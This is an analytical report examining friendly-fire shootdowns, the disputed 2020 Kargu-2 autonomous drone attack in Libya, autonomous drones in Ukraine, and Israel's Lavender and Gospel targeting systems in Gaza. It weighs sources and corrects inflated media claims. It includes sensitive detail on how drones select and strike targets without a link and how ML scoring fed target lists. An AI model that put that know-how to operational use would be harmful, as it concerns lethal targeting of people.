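The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors in the shootdown, all human or organisational: too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors challenging a colleague's mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days.

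That summary gives too little weight to equipment. Better training could have taught the crew to doubt the display, but it would not have corrected the display. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article mentions the IFF and radar malfunctions. A Navy official told reporters, including one from TWZ, that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

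Investigators blamed Hodges most heavily. They accepted that some circumstances were beyond his control, but judged that his decision to fire was not prudent and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

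Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, but the published accounts do not describe Aegis identifying the jets as missiles. The software classified them as "unknown", and people judged them to be missiles. The crew wrongly trusted the IFF, assuming it would have shown if the jets were friendly. The IFF worked intermittently, which might have been more dangerous than a complete and obvious failure.

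The *Vincennes* crew reported that the airliner was descending, although Aegis had correctly recorded its climb, while the *Gettysburg* crew had incomplete information. Both crews expected an attack, and both captains, under pressure, accepted their teams' account of the situation. Fogarty found Rogers prudent given what his crew told him, but the investigators in 2025 compared Hodges's decision with all the information available to him. Rogers would probably have been judged more harshly by that stricter standard.

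### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first official account, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

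Many people took this to mean that the missiles were fired from the ground, probably by a Patriot. Two days later The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. TWZ (2026) could not confirm this account but found it consistent with the damage to one aircraft and the survival of all the crews. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, points out that early official statements did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or the air.

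A video that appeared later in the week seems to show the F/A-18 and a burning F-15E close together. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, thinks the video is probably genuine and shows an attack with a heat-seeking missile. Heat-seeking missiles can home in without radar, so the American crews may have had no warning.

An attack at that distance is hard to explain as a failure of electronic identification, because the pilot could presumably see the other aircraft. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that an accidental launch was conceivable once but not three times. The former pilot suggested that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the Kuwaiti pilot then saw what he expected to see, but thought even this barely plausible. Visual identification has failed before. In 1994 the pilots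 of two American F-15s misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. Newdick also mentions the theory that the Kuwaiti pilot attacked deliberately, which he finds possible but hard to believe.

New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) links the losses to AI and Patriot's software but gives no evidence that either was involved. Later reports that a fighter was responsible make a Patriot error unlikely, and no role for automation has been shown. An F/A-18's computer can direct a heat-seeking missile to a radar track and signal when the target is in range, but the pilot still pulls the trigger.

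Kuwait accepted responsibility, and both countries opened investigations, according to the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026). Neither appears to have published its findings.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed into the sea near the Strait of Hormuz. An uncrewed boat picked up the pilot, who was in good condition. Iranian officials said that another American aircraft had hit the jet. Two days later, in preliminary findings, Central Command attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

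The US fighter that mistakenly fired on an F-16 near Iran was probably also an F-16. People familiar with the incident said both jets were defending ships against Iranian missiles and drones (Gordon, 2026: *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says*). An anonymous official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet that crashed (Toropin, 2026: *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), but it is unclear whether anything hit it directly before it went down (Slayton, 2026: *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

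No public evidence shows that automation played a part in this loss. The military has not disclosed what weapon the other aircraft fired, what its pilot saw or whether IFF and the data links were working. On the day of the preliminary findings, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace "friendly fire" in all such cases. The new term could cover both a pilot choosing the wrong aircraft and a missile switching from its intended target to a friendly one.

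## The disputed autonomous attack in Libya, 2020

The best-known claim that a weapon chose its own targets comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2021, a group of United Nations experts described attacks there in 2020 by "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Many news stories called this the first killing by an autonomous drone, although the experts had not written that such a weapon killed anyone.

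In early 2020 forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were threatening Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey supported that government with frigates, air defences, artillery and drones. On 27 March the prime minister announced an offensive, and by early June his forces had driven Haftar's away from the capital.

### What the UN experts wrote

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, whose main task was to monitor an arms embargo, discussed the attacks in part of two paragraphs of its 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). It wrote that large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It named the STM Kargu-2 as an example of such a system and also mentioned other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned arms company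 STM, is a small drone that dives on its target and explodes.

This wording is vague on the most important points. Given the "or", the large drones, which had remote pilots, could have carried out all the attacks. "Remotely" could mean that people controlled the weapons from a distance, or just that the attackers were far away.

The Panel's strongest claim is that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link to an operator, an ability it called "fire, forget and find". With an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, a person picks the target before launch and the missile then guides itself. "Find" implies that these weapons also searched for a target after launch. But a weapon that does not require a link may still have one, and the claim describes how the weapons were programmed, not what happened in any particular attack.

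It is also unclear which weapons the sentence covers. The Panel's table of arms deliveries to the government side includes a Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radar signals. The sentence would be accurate for a Harpy even if every Kargu-2 had an operator. But the Panel chose the Kargu-2 as its example, and a Harpy would have been of little use against convoys and infantry that had no radars.

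The same table lists the Kargu-2 as a Turkish delivery identified on 27 May 2020. Most accounts date the attack to March, and the AI Incident Database's *STM* page gives 27 March, but that is the day the prime minister announced the offensive. The drones may have arrived before the Panel identified them, but the Panel gives no date for any attack by a Kargu-2.

The Panel refers readers to an annex, a one-page infographic, for more detail on the Kargu-2. The Panel says these infographics are meant to give details and evidence of major embargo violations. To show such a violation, it had to prove that Turkey supplied the weapon, but not how anyone used it.

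Trimble wrote in *UN*, an Aviation Week article, that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source. But in the report, that footnote belongs to the next sentence, about jamming, and the sentence about programming has no footnote. A more general note two pages earlier lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses and social media commentary, so readers cannot tell which of these, if any, supports the claim. The Panel also does not name a victim, place or operator, or say which mode a drone was in.

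### How the claim became a first killing

The passage attracted little attention until late May 2021, when New Scientist and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote about it. Small changes to the quotations then made the claim stronger. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) left out "remotely" from "hunted down and remotely engaged". A CNET passage, reproduced in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, left out the large piloted drones, which made it seem that the autonomous weapons had carried out every attack. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* put "autonomous mode" in quotation marks, but neither of the Panel's two paragraphs contains those words.

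The claim that people died in the attacks came partly from a misreading of the Panel's report. The Verge, in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" in the attacks, but the Panel had used those words about Pantsir air-defence systems. Connecticut Public (2021) carried an NPR story under a headline about a first battlefield killing, although the story acknowledged that the Panel had not explicitly reported one.

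Other coverage was more careful. Zachary Kallenborn, the drone researcher who wrote the Bulletin's article, said in The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) that the Panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that a drone acting autonomously had harmed someone. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the newspaper that the Panel had not established how independently the drone acted or what difference it made. Franke's reading is closer to the text, because the implication Kallenborn described depends on assuming that everything the Panel wrote about a group of weapons applied to the Kargu-2.

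### How the Kargu-2 works

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone that one soldier can carry. According to STM's *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, a brochure apparently from August 2021, it can fly for 30 minutes with a 1.3-kilogram warhead, and its radio link reaches 6.5 kilometres, or 10 with an external antenna. STM gives a cruising speed of 54 kilometres an hour for another of its multi-rotor drones. At that speed, a Kargu-2 would cover 27 kilometres in half an hour, well beyond the range of its link.

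Software can handle navigation, target recognition and the strike as separate tasks in an attack. The drone can navigate by following preset points without anyone steering it. To recognise targets, it uses a learned classifier that sorts objects in the camera's images into categories such as "person" or "vehicle". To strike, it needs a particular object to aim at, which tracking software keeps in the centre of the picture while the drone dives. Software can recognise a lorry and mark it on a screen but still leave the order to strike to an operator.

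In the brochure, STM describes the strike as "fully performed by the operator", who can also abort the mission. Before the UN report, the company had emphasised autonomy. Its earlier description, repeated in sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020), mentions "autonomous and manual modes" and machine learning on board the drone.

Even the later brochure is ambiguous. It advertises an add-on called KERKES that lets drones carry out missions without satellite navigation or radio contact, and a radio-signal seeker for the Kargu with "automatic target selection". Without radio contact, an operator could approve a strike only by picking the target before losing the link. But the drones in Libya may not have had these features. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) warns that public descriptions cannot establish which automated features armed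 forces use.

### The denials and the older weapons

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked autonomously. He said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack at any time before impact, according to the EurAsian Times, citing Nikkei Asia. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the claim but conceded that Turkey could field the technology. He said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order.

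Both men had reason to protect the reputation of Turkish drones, and neither published records of the drones' use. Demir's argument also depends on who operated the Kargu-2s. The Panel does not specify whether Turks or Libyans launched them, and a Turkish procedure would not necessarily bind Libyan crews.

Franke and other critics disputed the claim that such an attack would have been the first of its kind. The Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and attack any radar whose signal matches its preset frequencies. Its manufacturer advertises it as "fully autonomous", and it meets the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon.

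Kallenborn replied in the Verge article that a child walking down a street does not carry a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) makes a similar distinction, describing the Kargu-2 as an anti-personnel weapon that can select people by their appearance. That would be an important new capability, but the description assumes that STM's early advertising was accurate. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) cites an assessment that no weapon in service combined lethal force with machine learning, but notes that STM's advertising suggested otherwise.

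*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that the drones were probably partly autonomous. They could probably pick out moving objects in video, but people had still programmed the mission. UNIDIR argues that if the software only locked on to a target and followed it, the drone was more like a heat-seeking missile.

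### Four claims in one

The headlines combined four claims, and the evidence for them is unequal.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Kargu-2 was in Libya | The Panel lists it as a Turkish delivery, and the reported denials dispute only its autonomy | The date it arrived is uncertain | Strong |
| It flew without a link | The Panel's sentence about programming | The sentence covers several weapons and describes no particular flight | Weak |
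| It chose the target itself | The word "find" and STM's early advertising | There is no public log, recording or operator's account, and STM denies it | Weak |
| It killed someone in such an attack | The Panel's general account of attacks on retreating troops | The Panel identifies no victim, and other weapons hit the same forces | Very weak |

Jamming would have given the crews a reason to use drones that could work without a data link, but that is not evidence that they did. Deaths would also be hard to attribute to the drones because, as King's College London war studies lecturer Jack McDonald pointed out, the same offensive involved howitzers and long-range rockets.

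A first killing requires all four claims to be true of the same attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the first claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the second a 50 per cent chance if the first is true, the third a 50 per cent chance if the first two are true, and the fourth a 70 per cent chance if the first three are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 17 per cent, even though no claim is unlikely given the ones before it. If there were many attacks, the chance that all four claims were true of at least one would be higher, but the Panel does not say how many there were.

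### How investigators could tell

A video of a drone hitting a lorry cannot show whether the operator or the drone selected the target. The table describes a hypothetical attack of each kind.

| Seconds before impact | Operator chooses | Drone chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The link is working | The drone flies out of range and loses its link |
| 30 | The operator marks a lorry on the screen | The software gives an object a score of 0.83 for "lorry" and selects it |
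| 20 | Jamming cuts the link | The drone still has no link |
| 20 to 0 | The software follows the lorry and steers into it | The software follows the lorry and steers into it |

Investigators need to know whether the drone selected the lorry before or after it received its last signal from its operator. Video of the last 20 seconds would show the same dive in both cases, and a radio receiver switched on at that point would detect no commands in either.

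The drone's log could resolve this if it recorded the time of each event. The warhead may destroy the log, however, so a drone that failed to explode would be more useful than fragments. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) adds that military drones may have encrypted data or self-destruct mechanisms.

Investigators can still rule some things out from wreckage without a log. Kallenborn argues that a drone with no means of receiving commands almost certainly attacked autonomously, and that one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. The second test is less reliable, because a Harpy can select a radar as its target without such a chip. Neither test would settle the Libyan case if the wreckage contained both a radio and a processor for analysing images, because the drone could have attacked autonomously or under human control.

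Other evidence would have to come from the people who used the weapon. A recording of the operator's screen might show someone marking the target. Purchase contracts and software licences could show whether a customer had bought an autonomous attack feature, and training manuals could show whether crews had learned to use it. Intercepted orders might show that a commander told them to switch it on. Survivors could establish when and where the attack happened and who died, but only the crew would know what they had selected beforehand.

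The number of drones in an attack is a poor guide to whether they were autonomous. Kallenborn suggests that hundreds attacking together would probably be too many for individual operators to control, but one person can order a whole group to attack. According to Defence Industry Europe's *STM conducts Türkiye’s first live-ammunition swarm UAV test*, a single operator controlled a group of Kargus that split up to attack three assigned targets on one command. In a video from STM (2025), six Kargus detect a mock vehicle and a group of personnel and automatically divide the targets among themselves. This evidence shows more about what the Kargu can do now than about what it did in Libya in 2020.

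*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) proposes requiring armed forces to keep the evidence themselves. For each attack, they would store what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. A computer would immediately turn this record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. The control station would send its hash to the drone, so finding it there later would prove that the two had been in contact. Inspectors would collect the hashes, and months later they could ask for the full record and check that it produced the same code. Drones that destroy themselves in an attack would send their data back before impact.

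The scheme could help a state prove that a person had controlled an attack, but a missing record would not prove that an attack was autonomous. The link might have failed after the operator chose the target, or the state might be hiding the record for another reason. No such records are publicly available for Libya.

### Reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine

Claims about autonomous attacks in Ukraine often fail to distinguish between following a target and choosing one. Jamming often cuts a drone's link to its operator as it approaches, so developers have added software that takes over for the last seconds. STM sells a drone of this kind. Its *KARGUFPV Kamikaze UAV* describes an operator flying the drone by live video, with computer vision guiding the final dive. If a person picked the tank and the software only followed it, the drone flew without a link but did not choose its target.

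In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. It claimed that the software could identify military vehicles and attack them without an operator, which goes further than guidance in the last seconds of flight. But Saker was promoting its own product, and nobody has published a log or recording that would confirm such an attack. In 2024 Altmann wrote only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya and Ukraine.

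The evidence is stronger for the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly choose its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence examined recovered drones and reported finding a small computer with an Nvidia processor capable of running image-recognition software. The drone's use in Ukraine is therefore well established, and its ability to fly without a communications link is plausible.

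Investigators cannot tell from the processor whether the V2U chose its targets in a particular attack, because the same hardware could follow an object that an operator had marked. Ukrainian intelligence also has an interest in drawing attention to foreign parts in Russian weapons, though other investigators could check the parts. To show that a V2U had killed someone it selected itself, investigators would need to link a particular drone to a death and establish that nobody had picked the target before the drone lost contact.

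## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza, from 2023

Both sides accept that people approved the strikes in Gaza, but they disagree about how carefully those people checked targets that software had helped to find. The dispute over Libya, by contrast, is about whether a weapon chose its own target.

On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Israel responded with heavy bombing and then a ground invasion of Gaza. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). The ministry does not say how many of the dead were fighters.

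Much of the public evidence about the software comes from +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which +972 published in November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used the software to find targets. The publications shared these accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). All the sources were anonymous, and none produced a log of the system's decisions. But they had first-hand knowledge, and some defended the software.

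### Buildings, people and homes

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets, which can include the family homes of suspected militants. The army's targeting directorate feeds it drone footage, intercepted communications and records of people's movements, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a paper by the London defence think tank RUSI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in 2021 the new system produced 100 in a day.

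The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said they had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, they attacked 100 to 125 a day. These figures do not show how many of the targets came from the Gospel.

Abraham's sources said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

"Where's Daddy?" tracks people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does this, but could not confirm other technical details.

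None of these tools fires a weapon. Like the American Maven system, they are targeting decision-support systems.

### From a score to a strike

To train Lavender, developers gave it data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program learned which features these people shared and looked for them in everyone else. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, suggests features for a similar machine. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though civilians also change phones and move house during a war.

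Human Rights Watch thinks the method was probably "positive unlabelled learning". In this method, developers label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, because they do not know which of the others are militants. They do not have to identify thousands of civilians by hand, but the training data contain no confirmed civilians, so developers cannot use those data alone to measure how often the program mistakes a civilian for a militant.

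Officers then chose the score above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but its size changed constantly with this threshold. When there were too few targets for the day, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times a broader definition of a Hamas operative added police officers and civil defence workers to the list.

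About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's list without examining the reasons for each name. For a suspected junior militant, officers then only had to check that the target was a man, because the groups' military wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each check, sometimes just listening to a voice. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

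This check could show that a woman was using the phone, but not that Lavender had marked the wrong man. B. said most of the mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man.

Officers then entered names into "Where's Daddy?" and similar programs. One source said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

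Before a strike, another program estimated how many civilians were in the house. According to Abraham's sources, it took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the proportion of the neighbourhood's people who seemed to have left. If half had left, it counted a house of ten as five. This may work for a whole neighbourhood, but it works badly for a single house because families tend to leave together. The house probably contains ten people or nobody, and an alert that the target has come home makes ten more likely. If the limit is five civilians, the estimate can allow a strike that kills about twice as many.

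Two sources said Israeli commanders had set a fixed limit on how many civilians could be killed in a strike on a junior militant, which one put at 15 and the other at 20. For some senior militant commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. Three sources said that, to save more expensive bombs, the air force attacked junior suspects only with unguided ones, which could destroy the whole house.

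Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. In one case, the target was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. The sources said the army did not check afterwards whether strikes on junior suspects had killed the target or how many civilians had died.

### What a 10 per cent error leaves out

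Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, which is a rough estimate of how many people Lavender wrongly marked. It is not an estimate of deaths, because nobody has published how many people on the list the air force attacked.

Even as an estimate of wrongly marked people, the figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 3.4 percentage points, so the number could be from about 2,400 to 5,000. The error rate would also change with the threshold. Suppose the officers checked a list of 20,000 people, of whom 2,000, or 10 per cent, were wrongly marked, and then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 25 per cent were wrongly marked. The full list would contain 6,250 mistakes, an error rate of 17 per cent, even though the original check was accurate.

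Lavender's error rate was probably higher than 10 per cent when its list peaked at 37,000 people, unless Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership was much too low. At a 10 per cent error rate, 33,300 of those people would have been militants. +972 Magazine reported that Israel estimated there were about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, but Lavender would still have had to find the great majority of both groups, including junior members whom, according to B., Israel had not routinely tracked.

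The result also depends on what the checkers counted as a correct identification. They tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and police. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had labelled civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" in the training data. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

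The 10 per cent figure also excludes mistakes made after identification, such as bombing a house the target had left. Most importantly, it excludes relatives and neighbours killed with the target, so a strike that kills a real militant and 15 civilians counts as a success.

### What the IDF say

The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom they could attack. They denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They also rejected the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

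A longer IDF statement (2024, updated October 2026) describes the procedure. The Gospel suggests structures for an analyst to examine, and Lavender organises information about people. The analyst must check the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. The procedure requires a separate assessment for each strike and forbids relying on either tool alone.

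The denial that the software makes predictions is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that compared people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, in Abraham's account. Human Rights Watch also examined the presentation, which described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", and believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The IDF might use the name Lavender only for the database, not for the program that scores people in it, but that would not explain its broader denial.

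The IDF's account of human checks is harder to test, because they have not published records of how long analysts spent on each target or how many of Lavender's suggestions they rejected. The lecturer also said that people made the final decisions. The IDF describe what their rules require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did, so both could be accurate if officers did not follow the rules.

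### Later evidence

The casualty limits have the strongest support from other reporting. In December 2024 The New York Times, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order on the first day of the war had allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. That figure matches the higher of the two limits Abraham's sources gave. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after 7 October but said it had continued to follow the law.

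In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found further evidence in the source code of the military's evacuation website, which contained internal data apparently published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave the number of attacks in each, along with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The population figures are consistent with the crude estimates that Abraham's sources described. However, Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military had used the data, or document when or where it had used any of the targeting tools.

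United Nations investigators have established more about the deaths than about the software. In November 2024 the UN human rights office said that women and children made up nearly 70 per cent of the 8,119 deaths it had verified, and that about 80 per cent of the victims had died in residential buildings. Those figures are consistent with a policy of bombing militants at home, but strikes on tunnels or on other targets in crowded areas could also produce them. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding Israel rejected. The commission's conclusion concerned the conduct of the war as a whole and did not establish how officers had used Lavender.

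In May 2025 Microsoft said it provided Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation, but had found no evidence that anyone had used them to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and sources said officers had used the recordings to help find targets. In September Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of that report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It cut off some services to a unit in the ministry.

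Microsoft reviewed its own business records but not the contents of the recordings. Its disclosure therefore supports the claim about storage but does not show that a particular call led to a strike, or that Lavender ran on Microsoft's cloud. Google, which shares a large Israeli government cloud contract with Amazon, has said the contract is not aimed at classified or military work involving weapons or intelligence.

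The most recent testimony comes from *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the Guardian produced the film, which draws on testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier reporting. The film adds witnesses but is not fully independent confirmation, because Abraham directed it with Rachel Szor.

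The film also puts less of the responsibility on the machine than Abraham did in 2024, when he wrote that thousands of people had died "because of the AI program's decisions". Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, call the killing of civilians "a calculated and intentional act". A faulty program could explain the deaths in the 2024 account, but the film's account requires people to have known and accepted what would happen.

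The IDF disputed the film's allegations when the Guardian released it online in December 2026 (i24NEWS, *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA*, 2026). Grobman, in *NAZA’s allegation of a system* (2026), argues that the witnesses saw only part of the process, and that intelligence and casualty estimates informed commanders' decisions but did not replace them. His argument is a fair caution about how much an intelligence officer can know, but it is less persuasive about the casualty limits, because several of Abraham's sources said they had applied those limits themselves.

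### Software errors, casualty limits or speed

People have blamed the civilian deaths on the software's mistakes, the limits commanders set and how fast officers approved targets. A hypothetical example shows how much each could matter.

Suppose officers order 1,000 strikes on homes, each aimed at one marked man, and 10 per cent of the men are civilians. Besides the marked man, half the homes contain two civilians and half contain eight. Every strike kills everyone in the home. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

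| Change | Strikes | Wrongly marked men killed | Other civilians killed | All civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| The software makes no mistakes about identity | 900 | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Commanders allow no more than five other civilians per strike | 500 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Approval takes twice as long, halving the number of strikes | 500 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,550 |

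Perfect identification would prevent only 12 per cent of the civilian deaths, because most of the victims are people the software never marked. Even if 30 per cent of the marked men were civilians, removing the strikes on them would prevent only about a third of the deaths. Errors in counting residents could matter more, since they can make a strike that exceeds the limit appear to be within it.

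The timing of the deaths also suggests that Lavender's errors were not the main cause. The army approved automatic use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war. By then, Gaza's count of the dead included 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men, according to +972 Magazine. In the first five days, half of the targets (1,329 of 2,687) were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which the army did not need Lavender's scores to choose. Sources said the army attacked them partly to put pressure on civilians.

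Strikes on tunnels also killed people. *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a +972 investigation reprinted by AURDIP, cites a military intelligence source who said the army often knew only roughly where a target was underground and bombed a radius of "tens and sometimes hundreds of meters".

The sources disagree about how long the bombing of junior militants lasted. One, E., said it happened only in the first week or two. Another said officers added everyone on Lavender's list a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, much of this bombing happened before the army approved automatic use of the list, and Lavender had less influence than Abraham's headline suggests.

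There is more direct evidence that the casualty limits affected strikes. B. said the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and that this made it "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house with a whole family inside. Commanders later raised the limit. If his account is accurate, the lower limit prevented strikes without any change to the software.

Speed increased the effect of those limits. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to more emphasis on speed than on accuracy, but warns that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes Lavender's approach as not very different from what intelligence officers had done by hand, only much faster. Fixed casualty limits also saved time because officers did not have to weigh each case from the beginning.

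Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings. Halevi's reply suggests that slow target approval had held back the bombing and that software could remove this obstacle, but Netanyahu's answer suggests that the government might have ordered heavy bombing without the software. The exchange therefore supports Ben Daniel's claim about pressure from leaders better than his claim that AI was necessary.

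Commanders' decisions to bomb junior suspects at home and accept many civilian deaths probably mattered more than Lavender's mistakes about identity. The software allowed them to carry out those decisions against far more people, but the public evidence doesn't allow an estimate of how many more.

### Records that could separate the causes

The military's own records could answer much of this.

| Possible cause | Evidence to look for |
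|---|---|
| Errors about identity | An independent check of a random sample of the people attacked, with each person's score and the evidence against him |
| Errors about location or the number of residents | The time of each alert and bomb, the program's estimate, and the number and identities of the dead |
| Casualty limits | The dated orders, compared with civilian deaths per strike before and after each change |
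| Fast approval | The time spent on each target, and how often longer checks led officers to reject one |

The changes in the casualty limit would be especially useful to investigators. If deaths per strike fell when the limit dropped to five and rose when commanders raised it, while Lavender and its threshold stayed the same, the limit would be the likely cause. If the threshold changed at the same time, they would also need to compare strikes on people with similar scores.

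Airwars, which records civilian deaths in conflicts, has documented an alleged Israeli strike on the Alwan family's house in Jabalia on 25 October 2023. The strike killed at least 18 identified family members, including six women and seven children. It came soon after the reported approval of Lavender's list, but the public record does not show who the target was, whether any software had marked him, or how many civilians the officers expected to kill.

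### Why this was not a malfunction

The sources describe deliberate choices, unlike the software bug that made the Patriot battery at Dhahran look for a missile in the wrong place. They say the army measured Lavender's error rate, judged it acceptable and continued. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one of them told Abraham. Officers lowered the threshold because they wanted more targets, and "Where's Daddy?" was designed to alert them when people were at home.

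Abraham's sources said they had been told to treat Lavender's output almost as an order, so automation bias does not fully explain why they relied on it either. B. also gave a reason for preferring it, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

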